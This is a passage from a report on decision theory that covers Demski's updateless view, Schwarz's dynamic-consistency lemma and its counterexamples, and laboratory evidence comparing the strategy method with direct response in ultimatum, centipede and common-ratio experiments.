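Demski rejects the reconciliation, starting with the definition of a decision problem. Action theorists usually describe a *decision-point*, which consists of an agent's beliefs and utilities at one moment and the acts available to it. Demski instead defines a decision problem as a process that takes any decision procedure as input. The process may run the procedure at several decision-points, and it ends with an outcome and a utility. It resembles a world program, except that it gives the agent beliefs as well as observations.

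This makes it possible to ask whether an agent fits a problem. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. A causal agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so its smoking isn't evidence of the lesion, and the problem's statistics don't apply to agents of its kind. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that agent faces it. Bad results in an uncalibrated problem don't count against the agent. Someone who looks only at the decision-point can't detect the mismatch, because the beliefs there are coherent.

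Demski considers two standards of calibration. *Observation-calibration* lets Omega ask what the agent would do if it saw something that does not occur. *Subjective-state calibration* requires accurate beliefs even in such hypothetical questions, so the agent must allow that it might exist only in Omega's imagination. Observation-calibration seems to allow more decision problems. If one accepts it for that reason and judges procedures by their average utility, paying Omega is better and no separate question about the act remains.

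Demski admits that a procedure needs a prior to compare policies, and that the decision problem doesn't supply one. Updateless theory therefore defines a best procedure for each problem, but no single procedure that is best in all of them. Causal and evidential agents need only their present beliefs, though the causal agent's beliefs must include causal information.

A defender of refusing will object that judging an act by how well the procedure behind it does on average assumes the transfer premise. Demski's other argument doesn't rely on judging acts this way. He says an agent is centrally a large collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose. A shark's skin helps it glide and its heart pumps blood, and the parts of an animal generally don't work against each other. Good advice to an agent, he argues, should likewise not set its decisions against one another. A theory that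 treats acts in isolation ignores the continuity of purpose that makes them the acts of one agent.

Demski suggests one way to make this exact, though not the only one. A procedure involves conflict if some other procedure would be better by the lights of at least one decision-point that the problem consults, and worse by the lights of none. Two versions of counterfactual mugging come out differently on this test:

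- In the symmetric version, where Omega makes its offer on both sides of the coin, always paying yields 90 on each side and never paying yields 0. Each decision-point prefers always paying, so never paying involves conflict.
- In the original version, Omega consults the agent only about tails. Judged by the beliefs the agent has there, refusing is better by 10. No other decision-point exists to complain.

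So continuity of purpose rules out updating and refusing in the symmetric version, but not in the original. Demski seems willing to accept something like this. He sketches a theory in which an agent may be uncertain about what it ought to care about, and may refuse Omega because it wants utility in the actual world, not in a world where the coin fell the other way. The theory's agents range from fully updateless to updating on everything. Shared purpose then limits which policies are reasonable, but doesn't single out the one that is best according to the prior.

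Others deny that an agent has any such obligation to make its decisions fit together. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, appeals to Brian Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, on which a person is not, in principle, one decision-maker across different times, and her decisions tomorrow are no more unified with today's than another person's are. Demski's examples from biology don't refute this, since they describe how agents usually are, and he grants that there are exceptions. But the time-slice view also has a drawback, since it gives no grounds for criticizing the agent that gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, even though every one of its time-slices would have preferred 90.

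### When a plan survives being carried out

Schwarz accepts that an agent controls only its present act, and asks how far plans and acts can still agree. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* he argues that an agent should treat its own future acts like those of another agent. Comparing whole plans assumes that the agent controls its later acts, which it doesn't. On his view, an agent often can't choose a policy at all, which counts against the premise that it is rational to choose the best one.

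Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, nevertheless proves a lemma that gives plans some stability. Let P be a plan that consists of the acts A₁, …, Aₙ. Suppose the agent is certain that it will carry out P, and let Cr_P(w // X) be its credence that the world would be w if it did X. With V(w) as the value of w, the causal expected utility of X is

EU_P(X) = Σ V(w) · Cr_P(w // X).

The lemma states that if P has the highest EU_P of all plans, then at every later point i the rest of the plan, Aᵢ, …, Aₙ, has the highest EU_P of all the ways to continue. It rests on two assumptions about supposing:

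- *No-Backtracking*: supposing that later acts were different leaves the earlier acts as they were.
- *Similarity*: if A is certain on the supposition that B, then supposing B amounts to supposing A and B together.

The proof compares P with the plans that begin with the same acts and differ only from point i on. P is at least as good as any of them. By No-Backtracking, an agent that supposes a different continuation still takes the earlier acts for granted. By Similarity, supposing the continuation alone gives the same result as supposing the complete plan with those earlier acts. The continuations therefore rank in the same order as the complete plans.

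The lemma doesn't guarantee that a causal agent will carry out the plan, because another continuation may pass the same test and look better. In Schwarz's example, *Two Buttons*, an agent may press a first button and later a second. A reliable predictor has predicted both choices. If she predicted that the agent would press only the first, pressing neither yields 15 and anything else yields 12. If she made any other prediction, pressing both yields 10 and anything else yields 0.

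Pressing both buttons is the only plan that passes the test of being best assuming the agent adopts it. The plan of pressing only the first button fails, because an agent that expected to follow it would do better to press neither. But once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer press neither, so stopping there passes the test and yields 12 instead of 10. An agent that picks the best option that passes will abandon its plan and do better as a result. If passing the test is enough to make an option permissible, the agent may also continue as planned.

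Schwarz also adapts a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the agent does better without the power to choose a plan. An opaque box contains 100 dollars if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and the transparent box is empty. The agent may take one box, take both, or decide by a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee. The agent must then bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins 75 dollars or loses 25.

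| Plan | One box predicted | Both predicted |
|---|---|---|
| one box, bet "accurate" | 125 | −75 |
| one box, bet "inaccurate" | 75 | 75 |
| both, bet "accurate" | 25 | 25 |
| both, bet "inaccurate" | 175 | −25 |
| coin, bet "accurate" | 75 | −25 |
| coin, bet "inaccurate" | 125 | 25 |

If the agent chooses a whole plan, only the last row is stable, and it is worth 75. An agent that expected to follow the first row, for example, would be sure that the box held the money and would switch to taking both boxes and betting on "inaccurate", for 175. If the agent makes the two choices separately, it can't change both at once. Having taken one box, it does best to bet on "accurate". Expecting to bet that way, it does best to take one box, and it ends up with 125. The agent would be wrong to bind itself to a plan here, so the argument from binding doesn't always support choosing plans.

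The lemma assumes that no relevant information arrives between the choices, and this is its most serious limit. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a case that tests this assumption. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay 60 dollars to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A predictor has left empty the box that she expects the agent to end up with, put 100 dollars in the next one, and put a bill for 100 dollars in the remaining one. Let x be the agent's credence that it will keep its box. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, so a causal agent always pays for the exchange. If the predictor is infallible, the agent ends up with an empty box and a loss of 60 dollars. Yet every plan that includes an exchange is worse than the plan of taking the final box at the start and keeping it.

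Schwarz answers in *More troublesome sequential choices* that no single plan here is best on the supposition that the agent adopts it, so there is no best plan for the lemma to preserve. Gallow argues that causal theorists can avoid the conflict between tree and table with a better account of when one decision is part of another. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) adds that, under the assumptions about belief that make causal theory inconsistent over time, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge.

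If the agent may pick its first box at random, randomising and not exchanging is a stable plan. Once the agent sees which box it has drawn, however, it prefers to exchange. Schwarz replied to Gallow that seeing the box counts as new information, so the lemma doesn't apply, but he found the case worrying and suspected that adding such information might cause a problem. A policy that assigns acts to observations needs such information at every step. The lemma therefore doesn't cover an agent that learns how Omega's coin landed before it decides whether to pay.

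## Whether people choose differently when asked for a whole plan

Many economists have run the same laboratory game in two ways, asking people for a single act or for a whole policy. Their results show whether people give the same answers either way, as an agent that maximises expected utility would.

### Two ways to ask a responder

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts the offer, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 dollars and the proposer may offer 5, 3 or 1.

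Under the *direct-response method*, the responder sees the actual offer and answers it. Under the *strategy method*, the responder fills in a form before learning the offer:

| Possible offer | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | accept | accept | reject |

The experimenter then looks up the answer to the actual offer and pays both players accordingly. The form is one of 2^3 = 8 possible policies. Some experimenters ask only for the lowest acceptable offer, which leaves four policies.

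*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) traces the strategy method to Reinhard Selten, who introduced it in 1967. Selten's subjects first played the game directly, then wrote out a complete strategy, which they could discuss and revise. Most experimenters now skip the practice rounds. They like the method partly because it produces more data. In one game, the first player could end the game or pass the decision to the second, and only five of 66 first players passed it on. The strategy method yielded 66 answers from second players instead of the five that direct response would have produced.

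The proposer never sees the responder's form, so the responder's answers about offers that the proposer didn't make can't affect the outcome. A responder who maximises expected utility should therefore give the same answers under both methods, as the doctor did. If the proposer could read the form first, the responder would gain by writing "reject" under 3 and 1, and the game would resemble the problems with predictors.

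People might still answer differently. An actual offer of 1 dollar may make a responder angrier than a box on a form, which would lead to more rejections under direct response. Chen and Schonger (2023) give a more general reason in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*. The two methods are equivalent in terms of money, but a responder's answer to one offer may affect how they feel when another offer comes.

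For example, suppose a responder thinks there is a one in ten chance of being offered 1 dollar, and standing up to an insulting offer is worth 50 cents to her, even if only on paper. If she is actually offered 1 dollar, she accepts, because a dollar is worth more than 50 cents. On the form, writing "reject" costs her only 10 cents on average, and she gets the satisfaction whatever the proposer offers, so she rejects. This violates the equivalence proof's premise that an answer matters only when its observation occurs. It also leads to more rejections under the strategy method, whereas anger should lead to fewer.

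### The 2011 survey

Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods:

| Answers each subject had to give | No difference | Mixed results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| one or two | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| three or more | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| all comparisons | 16 | 9 | 4 |

They cautiously concluded that differences are more likely when subjects make fewer choices. One might have expected the reverse, since two situations should be easier to imagine vividly than twenty.

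Punishment showed the clearest pattern. All five studies that measured it found less of it under the strategy method. In one, players could pay to punish someone who had announced a friendly move and then made a hostile one. Under direct response 56% did so, compared with 28% under the strategy method. In another, 42% punished a selfish move after seeing it, but nobody chose in advance to punish one. If the methods made no difference, the chance of all five studies finding less punishment under the strategy method would be 1 in 32. Four of the five studies also asked for no more than two answers, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of punishment from that of the number of choices.

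Counting studies is a crude measure because a small experiment can miss a real difference, and Brandts and Charness warned that journals may favour some results over others. They found no case where an experimental change affected behaviour under the strategy method but not under direct response.

More recent results are also divided. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports cooperation in 43.2% of 850 decisions under the strategy method and 45.9% under direct response, which is not a significant difference.

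### An ultimatum game played both ways

Chen and Schonger recruited 156 people through Amazon's online labour market. Participants first transcribed three paragraphs of text, so that those likely to drop out would do so before the game began. Half then played as proposers and half as responders in an ultimatum game over 50 cents, with offers in steps of 5 cents. Chen and Schonger randomly assigned responders either to answer the actual offer or to decide in advance how they would answer every possible offer. They didn't tell the proposers which method the responder would use, so the method couldn't influence the offers.

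Responders who saw the actual offer accepted it 92% of the time. The acceptance rate was 20 percentage points lower among those who answered in advance, or 22 points lower after adjusting for the size of the offer. With only 78 responders, the 20-point estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 8.5 points, so it is compatible with a gap of about 3 to 37 points.

In a second experiment, with 418 laboratory subjects, the acceptance rate for offers of the same size was 18 percentage points higher under direct response. When the instructions called the proposer a "dictator" and the responder a "subject", the gap grew to 27 points, but the increase was only weakly significant.

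These responders rejected more offers under the strategy method, whereas the survey had found less punishment under it. In the appendix, Chen and Schonger compared ultimatum games from 31 papers and found that the acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points higher under direct response. But only six of the strategy-method experiments reported acceptance rates, and the experiments differed in other ways. Giving more weight to larger experiments reduced the gap to 10 points, and weighting by citations made it statistically insignificant.

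A much larger online experiment, reported in *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), found neither pattern. More than 8,000 participants played a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and a small ultimatum game. The method didn't appear to change how often second players rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. However, second players were less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers under the strategy method, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes.

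The experiment also tested whether expectations matter. In the registered plan from *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, Chen and Roel (2019) proposed telling participants about earlier experiments in which most first players had been selfish, or in which most had been generous. They suspected that a second player who expects selfishness might fill in the whole form more harshly, even the answer to a generous move, instead of treating each observation separately.

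Researchers who want to know how people respond to actual offers have reason to treat direct response as the standard, as Chen and Schonger suggest. Those who want considered answers, as Selten did, have reason to prefer the strategy method, because people make fewer apparent mistakes under it. Neither result shows which answers are more rational. Even if an experiment shows that the same kind of person accepts a low offer when it arrives but rejects it on a form filled out beforehand, it can't establish whether that person ought to care more about the money or the insult.

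### Long and short lists of strategies

How an experimenter lists the possible strategies can also affect what people choose. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied longer versions of Ann and Bob's game, in which two players take turns to stop or go on. Each player had up to three turns. Given the payoffs, standard theory predicts that the first player stops at once.

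The same subjects played under three methods. Under the direct method, they decided at each turn they reached. Under the full strategy method, they chose "stop" or "go on" for all three turns, including any that their earlier answers ruled out. Under the reduced method, they chose one of four plans: stop at the first, second or third turn, or never stop.

In all six games that Hu and colleagues tested, subjects stopped later under the reduced version than under the full or direct version. The full and direct versions differed significantly in only one game. Asking for a plan therefore had little effect by itself, but merging plans with the same outcome made subjects stop later.

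Hu and colleagues explain this with a theory in which each player expects the others to reason less deeply than they do. The least thoughtful players pick at random from the options in front of them, so the number of options matters:

| Version | Options | Chance that a random player stops at the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 2 at each turn | 1/2 |
| full strategy | 8, of which 4 begin with "stop" | 1/2 |
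| reduced strategy | 4, of which 1 stops at once | 1/4 |

More thoughtful players consider that they might meet someone who chooses at random. Because the payoffs grow as the game continues, they also wait longer to stop if they expect the other player to stop later. The theory predicted the direction of the effect but not its relative size across the games. It fitted better once Hu and colleagues allowed every player to make some errors, with an error less likely the more it reduced the player's payoff.

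A player who maximises expected utility and expects an opponent to do the same would choose equally well from either list. The reduced list seems to change how some real subjects choose and what the others expect of them.

### Whether people carry out their plans

In some experiments in the 2011 survey, subjects gave a plan, learned which observation had occurred, and could then change their answer. In one, subjects decided whether to insure each of several possible sums before learning which sum they would get. Only two of 63 changed their decision afterwards, though Brandts and Charness note that people may dislike changing their minds. In a trust game, 12 of 80 second players paid a small fee to revise their answer. Six of them returned more money than planned, and six returned less.

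In another study, subjects departed from their plans more often when the plan involved punishment. In a game where each player in turn could cooperate with the next, three of 31 choices differed from the strategy the subject had submitted. When the experimenters recommended a strategy that responds to defection with defection, eight of 30 choices differed. Typically, these subjects had adopted the recommended strategy but then cooperated when it called for defection.

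Other experiments test whether people choose differently before and after a chance event. Suppose someone prefers 30 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 40 dollars. The same choice can appear in four versions:

| Version | What the person chooses |
|---|---|
| alone | 30 for certain, or an 80% chance of 40 |
| after a risk | the same, after surviving a 75% risk of getting nothing |
| before the risk | which of the two to take if they survive |
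| as one lottery | a 25% chance of 30, or a 20% chance of 40 |

Someone who maximises expected utility makes the same choice in every version, because the risk multiplies the value of both options by 1/4. But many people take the safer option in the first version and the riskier one in the last, a pattern called the *common ratio effect*. Their choice must change somewhere between those two versions.

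Comparing the first and second versions tests what Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, call separability, the principle that past events and outcomes that are no longer possible shouldn't affect a choice. Comparing the third and fourth tests whether people treat two successive risks like a single one. According to *When Allais meets Ulysses*, violations of that principle depend on how large the probabilities are.

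The difference between the second and third versions is the most relevant to this report, because it compares an act with a plan for the same act. The principle that the two should agree is called *timing independence*. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999) defines it as indifference between the two versions, so a person who satisfies it would pay nothing to choose earlier or later.

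In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money and found that people violated timing independence. Their result shows that the timing of a choice affects what people choose, but it doesn't show whether people foresee this effect.

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, studied what people do when their plans and later preferences conflict. Their three types correspond to McClennen's, except that they call the myopic type naive. Hey and Lotito recorded both subjects' decisions and how much they valued the decision problems. The doctor under the hospital's 1% ceiling shows why both kinds of data are useful:

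| Doctor | Value she places on the problem before the test | What she does after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| naive | −3.3 | treats |
| sophisticated | −10 | treats |
| resolute | −3.3 | doesn't treat |

A doctor's decision and valuation together show whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Both are needed because a naive doctor makes the same decision as a sophisticated one and gives the same valuation as a resolute one.

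In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. The resolute subjects evidently behaved as if they were following resolute plans, which bears on McClennen's claim that people can do so. Their behavior doesn't show that they have good reason to follow a plan they would no longer choose.

Georgalos (2016) found almost the opposite distribution in an experiment on investment under *ambiguity*, where subjects don't know the exact probabilities. Among subjects whose choices were sensitive to ambiguity, most were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. The proportions seem to depend on the task or on how researchers classify people, so neither experiment gives a general estimate of how common each type is.

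In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues add a fourth type, people who maximise expected utility. These people's later choices match their plans, so they have no conflict to ignore, resist or plan around.
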